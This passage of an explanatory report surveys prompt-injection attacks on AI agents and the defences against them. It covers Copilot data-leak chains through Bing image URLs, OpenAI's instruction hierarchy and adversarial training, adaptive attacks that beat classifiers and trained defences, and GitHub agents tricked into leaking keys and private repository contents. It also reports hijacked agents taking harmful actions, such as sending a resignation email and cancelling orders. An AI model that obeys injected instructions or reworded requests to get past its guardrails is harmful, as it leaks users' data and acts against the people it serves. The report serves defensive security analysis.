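Other attack chains appeared in 2026. *SearchLeak* (2026), published on 15 June by the data security company Varonis, describes an attack on Copilot's search of company data. It began with a link to a genuine Microsoft address that included text for the search box, and Copilot treated that text as a prompt. The victim had to click once, but the attacker did not have to get an email past a classifier, so the attack mainly tests the controls on output.

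Both defences failed again. Microsoft's step for turning web page code in an answer into harmless plain text ran only after the model had finished writing. Copilot displays an answer while the model is still producing it, so the browser had already requested the image by the time the step ran. The browser's policy allowed the request because it went to Bing, whose image search fetches pictures from whatever address it receives. Bing was already on the list of allowed addresses that Ravia had published a year earlier, and the repair to the Teams route had left this similar route open.

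Microsoft's 4 June advisory for this flaw (CVE-2026-42824), *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), rates it critical, with a score of 6.5, and lists it as fully mitigated and not exploited. Varonis advises developers to sanitize answers before the browser displays any part of them, and to treat every allowed service that fetches user-supplied URLs as a possible way for data to leak. In August, TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reported another attack chain from Varonis, CoSnitch, which Microsoft also patched on its servers.

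A closer parallel to EchoLeak came on 3 December 2026, when *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) disclosed three more attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot that started with an email and needed no click. The team that had found EchoLeak, by then part of the network security company Cato Networks, also found these. Each email sat in the inbox until an ordinary user request caused Copilot to retrieve it. Microsoft fixed the three flaws on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November, according to *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026). Cato knew of no real attacks, although *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) calls ReLeak a "campaign" in its headline. The researchers concluded that "too little progress has been made", as quoted in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026).

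Nexo Causal's *ReLeak* (2026) reports three ways to get data out of Copilot. The first was an image address, which again sent the data through Bing. The second was a link in a saved file. The third was code that reached the network from a sandbox, an isolated environment whose documentation said outbound traffic was blocked. Even a thorough filter on links in the chat window would not have covered that code. Each time Copilot gains a feature that can reach the network, Microsoft has to find and close the new exits before an attacker uses them.

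## ChatGPT's agents: training the model to resist, and limiting what it can send

OpenAI's browser, ChatGPT Atlas, has an agent mode in which the model reads web pages and clicks and types in the user's own browser. If the user is logged in to their mail and bank, the agent is too. Microsoft could try to list the places from which Copilot's answers may load images, but a browser agent has to visit whatever pages the task requires, and any of them may contain a stranger's instructions.

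OpenAI therefore has a strong practical reason to make the model enforce part of the boundary. There is also a good argument for doing so, because checking the user's rights cannot stop an action that she is entitled to take but doesn't want. The model, unlike the mail server, receives both her request and the stranger's text, so it is the part of the system best placed to judge that a request to summarise the morning's mail doesn't call for forwarding a tax return. A model that judged this reliably would also protect her from harms that no control on outgoing data can stop, such as a false summary. But it would have to stay reliable while somebody tried to mislead it, which is difficult.

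### Ranking instructions by source

OpenAI trains its models to follow an "instruction hierarchy", in which the model should obey the higher-ranked source when instructions conflict. An application sends text to the model in messages labelled by source. The system message comes from the model's provider, the developer message from whoever built the application, and the user message from the user. Tool messages rank last, and hold whatever a tool returned, such as a web page or a batch of emails.

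*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, defines the rule exactly. The rule starts with the set of all possible responses and goes through the roles from highest to lowest. At each role, it narrows the set to the responses that satisfy that role's instructions, unless no response left in the set does, in which case the set stays the same. If a developer tells a tutoring model never to reveal an answer and a student demands it, no response satisfies both, so the student's demand has no effect.

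The application attaches the labels, so someone who sends an email can't change how it is labeled. But the application can't guarantee that the model will follow the labels, because the model's response to them is only learned behavior.

The rule also leaves a gap for the mail assistant from the earlier sections. Under it, the model should follow a lower-ranked instruction whenever it is compatible with those above it. The owner asked the assistant to answer messages about meetings and never said not to send the stranger a private file. Read literally, the stranger's request for the file doesn't contradict the owner's instructions, so the model has to infer that she would object.

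### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

By 2025 researchers had published many defences against prompt injection, often reporting attack success rates close to zero. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, showed in *The Attacker Moves Second* that most of those figures were poor evidence that the defences worked. They argued that researchers had tested their defences on fixed collections of old attacks, or with generic search methods that took no account of the defence. The proper test is an adaptive attack, which is designed or optimised against the particular defence.

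They attacked each of 12 defences with the same basic loop, which proposed an attack, scored the result, and used the score to improve the next proposal. In some versions, a program ran the loop using the model's internal values. Others used a language model that learned from its successes, or a search in which a model kept rewriting the best candidates. The team also ran an online contest with more than 500 human participants. They deliberately gave the attackers plenty of computing power because they were testing whether a defence could hold at all, not how much computing power it would take to break.

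The attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the 12 defences. Against Spotlighting, the marking technique that Microsoft uses, the success rate rose from as little as 1 per cent with fixed attacks to over 95 per cent with these. Input classifiers did little better, and the most resistant let 71 per cent of attacks through. Another defence, MELON, runs the agent a second time with a dummy request in place of the user's and raises an alarm if both runs produce the same tool call. The search beat it 76 per cent of the time without information about how MELON worked, and 95 per cent with it.

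The results for training are the most relevant to OpenAI's approach. AgentDojo's fixed attacks had a reported success rate of 2 per cent against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, but the rate was 96 per cent under the adaptive search. The attacking model mostly beat the trained defences by imitating a system message, which exploits the ranking of instructions that the training was supposed to teach.

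These results are more than a year old, and they don't show that a current ChatGPT agent would fail at a similar rate. Nasr and colleagues' explanation for the failures has held up better. They pointed to earlier work on image recognition, where training on a fixed set of attacks had failed in the same way. Only training that generated new attacks against the model as it learned had given meaningful protection, and only against the kinds of attack used in training.

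### Putting the attacker into the training

OpenAI now trains this way. In the version Guo and colleagues describe, each exercise contains a high-ranked instruction, such as a ban on revealing a PIN, and a blank for a lower-ranked message. A second model fills the blank with an attack, tries it on the current version of the model in training, and revises it several times. A short program then checks whether the final response obeyed the high-ranked instruction, and the training rewards the model if it did.

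The exercises are otherwise easy, so a failure usually means the model obeyed the wrong party, not that it couldn't do the task. Because a model could also score well by refusing anything that mentions a password, some exercises contain harmless requests that only look forbidden, and refusing them counts as a failure. When the researchers left these exercises out, the model refused legitimate requests much more often.

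After this training, GPT-5-Mini's score on a fixed internal set of injection attacks rose from 44 to 100 per cent. The researchers also paid 127 people to attack the model on the hierarchy exercises, with bounties for success, and let them revise their attempts. These testers had beaten the original model on 36.2 per cent of tasks. They beat the new one on 11.7 per cent, despite making more attempts at each task. Adding a second model to check the responses reduced this to 7.1 per cent. An attacking model that the researchers trained against the finished defender also got through, and its success rate kept rising as its training went on.

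OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) describes the same approach applied to the browser agent. The automated attacker could test a candidate attack in a simulator and read the agent's full reasoning, which OpenAI doesn't show to outsiders. In one attack it found, a planted email caused the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against the attacks found this way and released it to every Atlas user. The company still wrote that prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully" solved, and compared it to scams aimed at people.

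OpenAI's attacker has since become much stronger. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model that learned by playing against a group of defending models, which improved alongside it. In a copy of a public competition, GPT-Red found a successful attack on the older GPT-5.1 in 84 per cent of scenarios, compared with 13 per cent for human testers. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, people had still done better than the automated search, by 100 per cent to 69 per cent on a selected subset.

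GPT-Red generated attacks for training GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's leading model in July 2026. That model failed on only 0.05 per cent of GPT-Red's direct attacks, in which the user tries to override a higher-ranked instruction. OpenAI's figure is less reassuring for one type of attack that an early version of GPT-Red discovered. This attack worked on GPT-5.1 up to 95 per cent of the time or more, and OpenAI says only that the rate on GPT-5.6 Sol is "below 10%".

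### Success rates in 2026

For the mail assistant, only indirect attacks matter. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition run by the testing company Gray Swan, in which some 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. Participants knew which harmful action to aim for, could read the conversation so far, and could revise an attack after each response. In most scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of the attack. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants still succeeded against Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios.

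Newer models have replaced most of those, and Gray Swan held further rounds of the competition up to August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Developers now test models with attacks from these rounds. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, reports a trial with 1,810 of them. With 15 attempts allowed per scenario, the estimated chance of at least one success was 8.5 per cent for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacks came from rounds held no later than April, so nobody had adapted them to Astra, and an attacker who did so would probably succeed more often.

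GPT-Red does adapt its attacks, and in that test Astra resisted 99.79 per cent of indirect attempts, up from 96.23 per cent. This figure is an average per attempt, and there is no fixed limit on how many attempts the attacker gets. It also partly reflects how well Astra learned from its training, because OpenAI used the same GPT-Red approach to train it. For jailbreaks, in which users try to get harmful help for themselves, OpenAI also tested Astra with attackers that it had kept out of the training. Testing against such attackers would be more informative for injection too.

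Anthropic's models have similar results. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 achieved the best result yet on Gray Swan's injection benchmark. Digital Applied (2026), a firm that summarised the card, gives a success rate of 0.41 per cent for adaptive attacks on coding tasks, with 200 attempts allowed per scenario. The rate for the earlier Opus 4.8 was 2.09 per cent.

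Models may resist attacks better in coding than in other settings, though. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface, the first attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time. The security company PromptArmor tests models on long office tasks, and its *FrontierBreach* reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor sells security services and has an interest in finding such failures, but even a few genuine ones would show that leading models are still vulnerable in this kind of work.

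TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* points out that such percentages are not the probability of a breach in actual use. That probability also depends on how often attackers try and whether one attempt helps with the next.

### What a 1 per cent success rate means

If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, independent of the others, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent. On the same assumption of independence, Astra's failure rate of 0.21 per cent against GPT-Red would give a chance of about 19 per cent over 100 attempts and 88 per cent over 1,000.

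Real attempts are not independent, so an estimate that assumes they are can be too high or too low. Suppose an attack always works on one mailbox in a hundred, because of how its owner has set up the assistant, and never works on the rest. The average success rate is still 1 per cent, but an attacker who sends 100 emails to one randomly chosen mailbox has only a 1 per cent chance of getting in, the same as if he had sent one.

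The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 show a milder version of this. If attempts on the graphical interface had been independent, a success rate of 17.8 per cent per attempt would have given the attacker an 86 per cent chance of succeeding within ten attempts and near certainty long before 200. VentureBeat reports 78.6 per cent after 200 attempts, or 57.1 per cent with additional safeguards, so in some scenarios the attacker evidently failed every time. The human testers in *IH-Challenge* succeeded on about 0.4 per cent of attempts against the trained model and averaged 52 attempts per task. If those attempts had been independent, they would have succeeded on about 19 per cent of tasks, but they succeeded on 11.7 per cent. The comparison is rough, since some tasks received far more attempts than others.

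But a real attacker may succeed more often than a competition's average suggests. The average includes all the failed experiments, while an attacker can experiment first and send victims only the version that worked. In the Gray Swan competition, successes against several models began to come faster after 4,000 to 9,000 attempts, possibly because participants had found something that worked and reused it. Dziemian and colleagues identified one group of nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. When they reran successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models they had originally worked on, at least half worked again.

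### The customer-service employee

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces one such fully developed attack, which outside researchers reported in 2025. The message looked like a colleague's follow-up about a restructuring. It mixed ordinary office tasks with a claim that the assistant had permission to submit an employee's details to an outside system. In testing, the attack worked 50 per cent of the time when the user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails about a new-employee process.

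OpenAI concluded that the most effective attacks now resemble social engineering, in which an attacker persuades someone to misuse their access. To catch these attacks, a classifier that screens incoming text has to detect a lie, often without the facts needed to recognize it. The model has the same problem, although it at least has the user's request.

OpenAI treats the agent like a customer service employee who can issue refunds and spends all day talking to strangers, some of whom falsely claim that their parcels never arrived. The employer trains its staff but expects some of them to be fooled anyway, so it uses software that caps refunds and flags suspicious messages to limit the loss from any one mistake. OpenAI advises developers to work out what controls a human agent should have in a similar situation, and to build those.

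One of GPT-Red's trials shows that such a limit is useful but easy to set wrongly. OpenAI had an AI-run vending machine in its office, and GPT-Red attacked it after practising on a simulation. GPT-Red got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, the lowest price the system allowed. It also got the agent to order a new item worth more than $100, offer that for 50 cents too, and cancel another customer's order. The minimum price held throughout, but a minimum tied to each item's cost would have prevented the bargains. It would not have prevented the cancelled order.

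### Sources, sinks and outgoing addresses

OpenAI uses source and sink analysis, a method from software security, to decide where the limits should go. A source is a place where an attacker can influence the system, and a sink is an operation that becomes dangerous if that influence reaches it. An attacker needs both. For the mail assistant, the inbox is a source and the sending tool is a sink. An agent that browses the web needs sources, so most of the effort has to go into limiting the sinks.

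According to OpenAI, attacks on ChatGPT most often try to make it pass private information from a conversation to an outsider. The model refuses in most cases the company knows of. For the rest, OpenAI has a check called Safe Url, which covers web addresses of the kind that carried the data out in EchoLeak.

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains how the check works. The company considered using a list of trusted sites but found it inadequate, partly because a trusted site may redirect a visitor elsewhere. It also worried that a strict list would produce so many warnings that people would learn to click through them. Safe Url instead looks up the exact address in an index of public web addresses, built by a crawler with no access to users' conversations. If the address is there, the agent may load it automatically, since an address that was already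 public is unlikely to contain a secret from this conversation. Otherwise, the agent has to find another route or the user gets a warning.

A check like Safe Url should have stopped EchoLeak's automatic request to Teams, because a crawler would never have come across that address with the victim's data attached. Neither the attacker's wording nor the model's judgement affects the result, so such a check is a much better candidate for a trust boundary than anything training can produce.

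This boundary is narrow, however. OpenAI promises only to prevent quiet leaks through the web address itself, and the choice of which public page to open can still carry a little information. A web page can also mislead the agent, and the agent can leak data by emailing the wrong person, without opening an unusual web address.

For emails and purchases, OpenAI relies partly on asking the user to confirm. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* describes the confirmation policy as instructions that tell the agent when to stop and ask. Unless other code also enforces the pause, an attacker who can steer the model can try to make it skip the confirmation. OpenAI tested the policy on office tasks with deliberately ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. The policy reduced Astra's rate of unauthorised transactions from 6.8 to 4.3 per cent, but the rate of data leaks was 4.3 per cent without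 the policy and 4.5 per cent with it.

### How far the comparison with people holds

OpenAI is right that an agent doesn't have to be impossible to deceive before anyone can use it. Firms already give authority to people who can be fooled. If an accounts clerk pays a forged invoice, the firm usually lowers the payment limit or requires a second signature, but still lets clerks make payments.

But a trick that fools one clerk may fail on the next, whereas every copy of a model has the same weakness. Different companies' models also share some weaknesses. In tests by Dziemian and colleagues, the attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44 to 81 per cent of the time on the other models, depending on the model. A limit designed for one employee may therefore be far too loose. If the same message works in 10,000 conversations, a refund cap on each conversation allows 10,000 refunds, so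 the employer would also need a cap on the total.

Probing a model is also cheap. The competition's $40,000 prize pool comes to about 15 cents per attempt and less than $5 per successful attack. A clerk who received hundreds of versions of the same false story would eventually tell somebody, but an attacker can often practise on his own account or, as GPT-Red did, on a simulation, so the victim's agent sees only the final version. The competition made attacks easier by revealing the conversation and the target action, which a real attacker would often have to guess.

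Identical copies give the defender one advantage that an employer doesn't have with its staff. When OpenAI finds a new attack, it can retrain the model and replace every copy, as it did with Atlas in December 2025.

OpenAI expects "a maximally intelligent AI model" to resist social engineering better than a human agent, but says that using one may not always be feasible or worth the cost. The evidence so far only partly supports this expectation. Among the Claude 4.5 models in the competition, the more capable ones were harder to fool. Across all 13 models, however, scores on a difficult science test correlated only weakly with resistance to attack. The correlation was not statistically significant, and the model's family mattered more. TechRepublic reports that in OpenAI's tests of the three GPT-5.6 models, indirect attacks succeeded 3.77 per cent of the time against Sol, 3.32 per cent against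 Terra and 2.94 per cent against Luna. Sol scored highest of the three on OpenAI's benchmark of professional medical questions and Luna lowest, so in these tests the most capable model was misled most often.

Training a model specifically to resist attacks therefore seems to matter at least as much as its general intelligence. More capable models will also write better attacks. OpenAI counts this as a strength of its own automated attacker, which improves with the underlying models, but outsiders who build attackers on capable models will benefit in the same way.

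## Coding agents on GitHub: moving the keys and the power to write outside the agent

OpenAI trains its agents to resist instructions in untrusted text, and limits what they can send in case the training fails. The designers of GitHub Agentic Workflows, a service that runs coding agents on the code-hosting site GitHub, planned mainly for that kind of failure. They assumed that an attacker would sometimes control the agent, so they tried to keep keys out of its reach and prevent it from changing anything directly.

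GitHub keeps each project's code in a repository. In a public repository, anyone with an account can usually open an issue (a bug report or request), comment on it, or submit a pull request (a proposed change to the code). Only people the owner has admitted can see a private repository. When an event such as a new issue occurs in a repository, GitHub's automation service, GitHub Actions, starts a virtual machine and runs the jobs the maintainers have set up for that event.

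Everything in such a job normally shares one trust domain. GitHub's *Under the hood* describes keys and access tokens stored in environment variables and configuration files, where every process on the machine can read them. This is convenient for ordinary scripts, which do what their programmer wrote, but an agent on the same machine reads text from strangers and can often run commands.

### Keys within the agent's reach

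In April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan disclosed "Comment and Control", an attack on this arrangement that he developed with help from Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. According to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, the attack worked against Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, which checks proposed changes for vulnerabilities; Google's Gemini CLI Action, which does routine coding tasks; and GitHub's Copilot Agent. All three read titles, comments or issues that outsiders could write, and ran in an environment that held secrets.

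The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* describes how the Claude agent could leak its Anthropic key, GitHub access tokens and other secrets on the machine. The Gemini agent published its own key in a comment. The secrets left through GitHub comments or logs, so a firewall that blocked unknown servers would not have stopped the leaks. The researchers also got past all three of Copilot's extra layers of protection, which included a filter on environment variables and a network firewall. The Copilot attack needed a victim to assign the attacker's issue to the agent, while the other two started automatically.

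All three companies confirmed the findings and paid small rewards. Anthropic received Guan's report in October 2025 and rated the flaw critical. It raised the severity score from 9.3 to 9.4 after learning that the flaw also exposed GitHub tokens, and paid $100. Google paid $1,337. GitHub first said it could not reproduce the Copilot problem, then paid $500 and classed the problem as a known architectural limitation. The Next Web reports that none of the companies published an advisory or assigned a CVE number, the identifier that vulnerability scanners look for. Someone running an older version might therefore never have heard of the problem.

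The repairs changed little. Google added warnings to Gemini's standing instructions, and Anthropic removed one command. Guan told SecurityWeek that both agents kept the rest of their tools, and that the attack on Claude would still work in principle with different text, though he had not attempted a full bypass. Removing one command resembles the repair that Hardy rejected for the Tymshare compiler, which was to make the compiler refuse the billing file by name.

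GitHub described the problem as architectural, which was more accurate than the diagnosis implied by either repair. A security reviewer has to read the change it is reviewing, including any text an attacker put there. In Guan's words, the injected text "is context that the agent is designed to process". But the reviewer doesn't need to read the change on a machine that also holds a GitHub token.

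Attackers had already exploited this kind of arrangement. Vaughan (2026) describes a February attack on Cline, a coding assistant used by thousands of developers, whose maintainers used a Claude agent to sort incoming issues. An attack hidden in an issue's title led to the theft of a token for publishing on npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages, even though sorting issues requires no right to publish software. The thieves used the token to release an unauthorised version of Cline.

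### A design that starts from a hijacked agent

GitHub published the architecture of Agentic Workflows in March, a month before Guan's disclosure. A maintainer writes a file that describes a task in plain language, such as answering each new issue, and includes a few settings. A compiler turns the file into an Actions workflow with fixed permissions, tools and network addresses. An agent such as Copilot, Claude or Codex then carries out the task whenever the chosen event occurs.

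The designers assume that the agent will try to read and change things it shouldn't, communicate over unintended channels, and abuse the intended ones. GitHub's *Security Architecture* lists what must still work correctly if the agent does all this: the hardware, the operating system's kernel, the container software, three privileged containers, the compiler and the workflow's settings. This list amounts to a trusted computing base that excludes the model.

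The agent runs in a container, an isolated environment with its own restricted view of the machine's files and network. But coding agents need the compilers and other programs installed on the machine, so GitHub gives the agent read-only access to most of the machine's file system and covers selected folders with empty ones. This protects a key stored in a file only if GitHub has covered the folder containing it.

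A firewall lets the container reach only the internet domains that the workflow's settings permit. EchoLeak showed that such a list cannot guarantee where the data ends up. In the default "strict" mode, the compiler at least rejects wildcards, which were one reason Copilot's list was so hard to check.

The agent also has to call a language model, whose provider requires a key. A separate program, the API proxy, holds this key, adds it to the agent's requests and forwards them to the provider. A hijacked agent can therefore use the key but cannot copy it for use elsewhere. GitHub warns that the proxy does not verify who is calling, so any other program inside the container may be able to use the key too. Spending caps limit some of the damage from misuse. By default, a run stops after 1,000 credits, or about $10, according to GitHub's home page for the product.

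A third container, the MCP gateway, holds the tool servers' credentials, and only the gateway can access them. (Supabase's connector also used the MCP protocol.) The gateway starts each tool server in its own container. The agent can read issues, code and pull requests on GitHub through the gateway, but the GitHub tool has no write access.

To post a comment, the agent calls a tool that only records the request. After the agent exits, other programs check all the recorded requests. They discard any type of write the maintainer did not authorise, limit the number of writes (for instance, to three pull requests per run), and remove unwanted links and anything that looks like a credential. A separate job then carries out the remaining requests. That job has permission for the type of write it performs, and no model's output can extend that permission.

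ScopeGate, described earlier, also checks each proposed action in ordinary code, but while the agent is still working. Staging lets GitHub examine a run's writes together before any takes effect. However, the agent cannot respond to the result of a write, such as a failed attempt to open a pull request, because the writes happen only after it has finished.

Before the writing job starts, a separate check also uses a model to search the recorded requests for leaked secrets, malicious code and policy breaches. This is normally the same model that did the work, with different instructions, so it may well share the agent's weaknesses. It has no write permissions and returns only a pass or a fail. Maintainers can set the check to warn instead of block. In July, during a run in warning mode on GitHub's own repository, the check produced no result, and the workflow still opened a pull request, with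 a notice that it needed manual review.

GitHub's firewall, proxy and gateway also log what passes through them. The logs let an investigator reconstruct an attack afterwards, but they don't prevent one.

This design would have prevented much of the harm in Comment and Control. An agent with no keys in its environment cannot print them in a comment, whatever a stranger persuades it to do. A mail assistant built the same way would never hold the owner's access token, and its replies would wait in an outbox until the assistant had finished, but one of those replies could still reveal the contents of a private message to the stranger.

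### Choosing what the agent reads by its author

Keeping hostile text away from the agent would avoid some of these problems. Earlier attempts, such as Copilot's classifier, looked for signs of an attack in the wording. *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, from GitHub's research team, GitHub Next, describes a filter that instead checks who wrote an item and whether a maintainer has since approved it.

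The filter gives the highest level of integrity to code that maintainers have merged into the project's main branch. Items by the repository's owners, members and collaborators rank second, items by other contributors third, and items by people with no history in the project last. A workflow's settings specify a minimum level. If a maintainer requires the second-highest level, which GitHub calls "approved", the gateway removes an outsider's comment from the results before the agent receives them. The filter does not judge wording, so making the comment more persuasive would not get it through.

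The program that makes the comparison is small and contains no GitHub-specific logic. It only checks one set of labels against another, and a separate program, called a guard, attaches the labels to each item. This design is much closer to Anderson's reference monitor than a classifier is. GitHub's *Weekly Update* (2026) of 18 March reports that the filter had begun to apply the "approved" level automatically in public repositories. GitHub's *Weekly Update* (2026) of 30 March reports that the service had since begun to store the notes that agents keep between runs separately for each level. Without that separation, a stranger's text could enter the notes of a lightly filtered workflow and reach a strict workflow through them.

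Maintainers can make exceptions by marking particular accounts as trusted, or by raising a single item to "approved" with a label or, if they have enabled it, a thumbs-up. A maintainer's disapproval overrides an approval, and no approval can admit a blocked user. These exceptions rely on somebody having read the item carefully. In Guan's attack on Copilot, the agent could read part of the issue that was invisible on the web page. A maintainer who approved such an issue would be approving text they had never seen, unless another step had already removed or exposed it.

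GitHub Next acknowledges that the filter also lets through everything from a compromised maintainer's account. A more common limitation is that some workflows, such as sorting bug reports from the public, require the agent to read what outsiders write, whereas an agent that refactors code can work entirely from merged files. For sorting, GitHub Next suggests admitting items by contributors and excluding accounts with no history. An attacker can get past that by first making an innocent contribution, and the other controls then have to limit what the agent can do after reading his text.

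### GitLost

On 7 July 2026 the company Noma Security described how an outsider could use Agentic Workflows to read an organisation's private repositories, which Levi, in *GitLost*, calls a critical vulnerability. The attacker only had to be able to open an issue in one of the organisation's public repositories, and needed no access to the organisation or stolen credential.

SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) describes the configuration Noma tested. The workflow started whenever an issue was assigned to someone. The agent read the issue's title and body and posted a comment in reply. It could also read other repositories in the organisation, including private ones.

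Noma's issue looked like a request from a sales executive. After an automated step assigned it, the agent fetched the README files (project introductions) from one public and one private repository and posted them in a public comment. The demonstration exposed one private document, but the agent could presumably have read other files in the private repository with the same access.

GitHub had guardrails that should have made the model refuse the request. A reader quoted in InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) points out that a slight change in framing got past them, although the request stayed the same. This is unsurprising given the results of *The Attacker Moves Second*. The designers of Agentic Workflows had also expected the model to fail sometimes, so the more interesting question is why the controls around the model didn't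 prevent the leak.

By default, only people with write access to a repository can start a workflow, according to GitHub's *Security Best Practices*. That rule applies to whoever triggers the run, and here an automated step triggered it on an outsider's behalf. The gateway kept the token and used it to fetch the private file, because the settings allowed the agent to read the repository containing it. The agent didn't steal a key, and it had no reason to break out of its container or contact a forbidden server.

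Read-only access made no difference because the attacker wanted to read private files. The control on writes passed the comment because the maintainer had authorised comments, and one comment is well within any sensible limit. The content checks look for credentials and suspicious links, and a README usually contains neither. The second model might have flagged something odd, but it receives only the agent's output and the context of the task, so it could not have checked the repositories to see whether a paragraph came from a private file.

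Integrity filtering might have stopped the attack earlier, because an outsider's issue falls below the "approved" level. SiliconANGLE and InfoQ describe the workflow's trigger, tools and access, but neither mentions its filter setting. Noma may have lowered the minimum, or the issue may have reached the agent by another route. *Security Architecture* describes one such route, in which the text of the triggering event goes through a cleaning step and then to the agent, while the filter covers what the agent fetches through GitHub's tools. In any case, a workflow that answers the public has to let the agent read some of what the public writes.

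GitLost illustrates the limit that *Kairos* pointed out, which is that an isolated agent can act on a stranger's behalf without exceeding its permissions. This agent was allowed to read a private file and to post a public comment. Each permission could be useful, for example if the agent needed private design notes to understand a bug and then had to tell the reporter that a fix was coming. The harm came from combining them, which put the private file's contents into the public comment. Each control checked a single action without accounting for what the agent had already read. Information-flow labels, which travel with data and restrict where it can go, would address this path directly.

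### A design flaw or an over-broad configuration

*Security Architecture* warns that the controls on staged writes do not protect against badly allocated permissions. The workflow that Noma attacked had such permissions, which is why Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) calls the agent misconfigured. GitHub's documentation supports this reading, since it states that an agent can by default read only the current repository and public ones. Someone has to create an additional credential and add it to the workflow before the agent can read other private repositories.

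Whoever supplied the credential gave a program that answers strangers access to files that strangers must not see. They could have restricted the credential to a few repositories or left it out. Maintainers can also run a workflow in a preview mode that writes nothing, or require a person to approve its comments, although waiting for approval makes automatic replies much less convenient.

Noma presents GitLost as a flaw in the product, and there is a good case for that too. GitHub supported adding the extra credential, and there are legitimate reasons to do so. GitHub's setting for restricting which repositories an agent may read defaults to every repository the credential can reach, so a maintainer who adds a broad credential has to remember to restrict the agent's access separately. The gateway handled the request for the private file, and GitHub's own code later posted the comment. Together,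 these components had enough information to detect the leak, but nothing connected the two events.

This kind of attack was not new. In May 2025 Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner had used an issue in a public repository to make an agent reveal private information through GitHub's official MCP server. In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, Willison described the cause as a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send data out. GitHub's engineers also knew that their new service did not cover this path. Before GitLost, GitHub Next had written that integrity filtering "cannot prevent leaks across repos", because the service tracked where private data went but did not yet restrict it. In the March account of the architecture, GitHub had promised to add controls "in the coming months" based on whether a repository was public or private.

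The two readings are compatible. A more careful maintainer would have avoided the leak, but GitHub sold the service as a way to run agents safely without supervision, and a dangerous combination of ordinary settings should at least have produced an error. Vijendra Malhotra, a technology executive quoted by InfoQ, argues that a private repository was always an organisational boundary rather than a security one, and that it held as long as everyone who read the code was a human employee. This goes too far, since GitHub did keep outsiders from reading private repositories directly. But he is right that the situation changed when the organisation gave a program with employee-like access the job of answering outsiders.

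Noma recommends giving agents only the permissions they need, limiting what they can post in public, and never treating user-controlled text as trusted instructions. A maintainer can enforce the first two in code, but the third depends on the model distinguishing user-controlled text from trusted instructions, which, as David C explains, it cannot do reliably.

### Closing the path from private to public

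GitHub's public response was limited. Noma had reported the problem privately and published with the company's knowledge, but according to The Next Web's *‘GitLost’*, GitHub did not answer questions from The Register. GitHub also had not added the warning about sharing keys between repositories that Noma proposed for the documentation.

The same article reports that GitLost "has no code fix". That fairly describes the model's susceptibility to a stranger's text, but ordinary code can prevent the leak by stopping an agent in a public workflow from reading private repositories. On 12 July, five days after Noma's disclosure, GitHub merged *feat* (2026), a change that adds a setting for switching off two protections of this kind, which implies that GitHub had already specified them. One restricts the agent to public repositories, and the other takes into account whether the place receiving the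 data is public. The change does not mention GitLost, so the timing may be a coincidence.

A maintainer who needs private data to flow into public places can exempt named tool servers from the check on destinations, or switch off both protections at once. In strict mode, the compiler rejects the second option. Maintainers therefore now have to enable the dangerous combination explicitly, and can't create it accidentally just by adding a credential.

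The change also shows how much depends on the compiler and settings, which are part of the trusted computing base. GitHub's Copilot coding agent wrote the change under a human engineer's supervision. The first version left the destination check on even when a maintainer asked to turn it off, and it accepted the names of servers that did not exist. An automated review found six problems, including these, and Copilot fixed them before the engineer merged the change. These mistakes were minor, but a mistake in this code could weaken the boundary for every workflow that relies on it, even if no agent misbehaved.

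GitHub made Agentic Workflows generally available in November. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) notes that the protections do not cover workflows that a maintainer has given direct write permission, or custom jobs that a maintainer has added. GitHub's home page for the product also says that custom steps "need separate review", and lists small virtual machines as an optional, stronger form of isolation.

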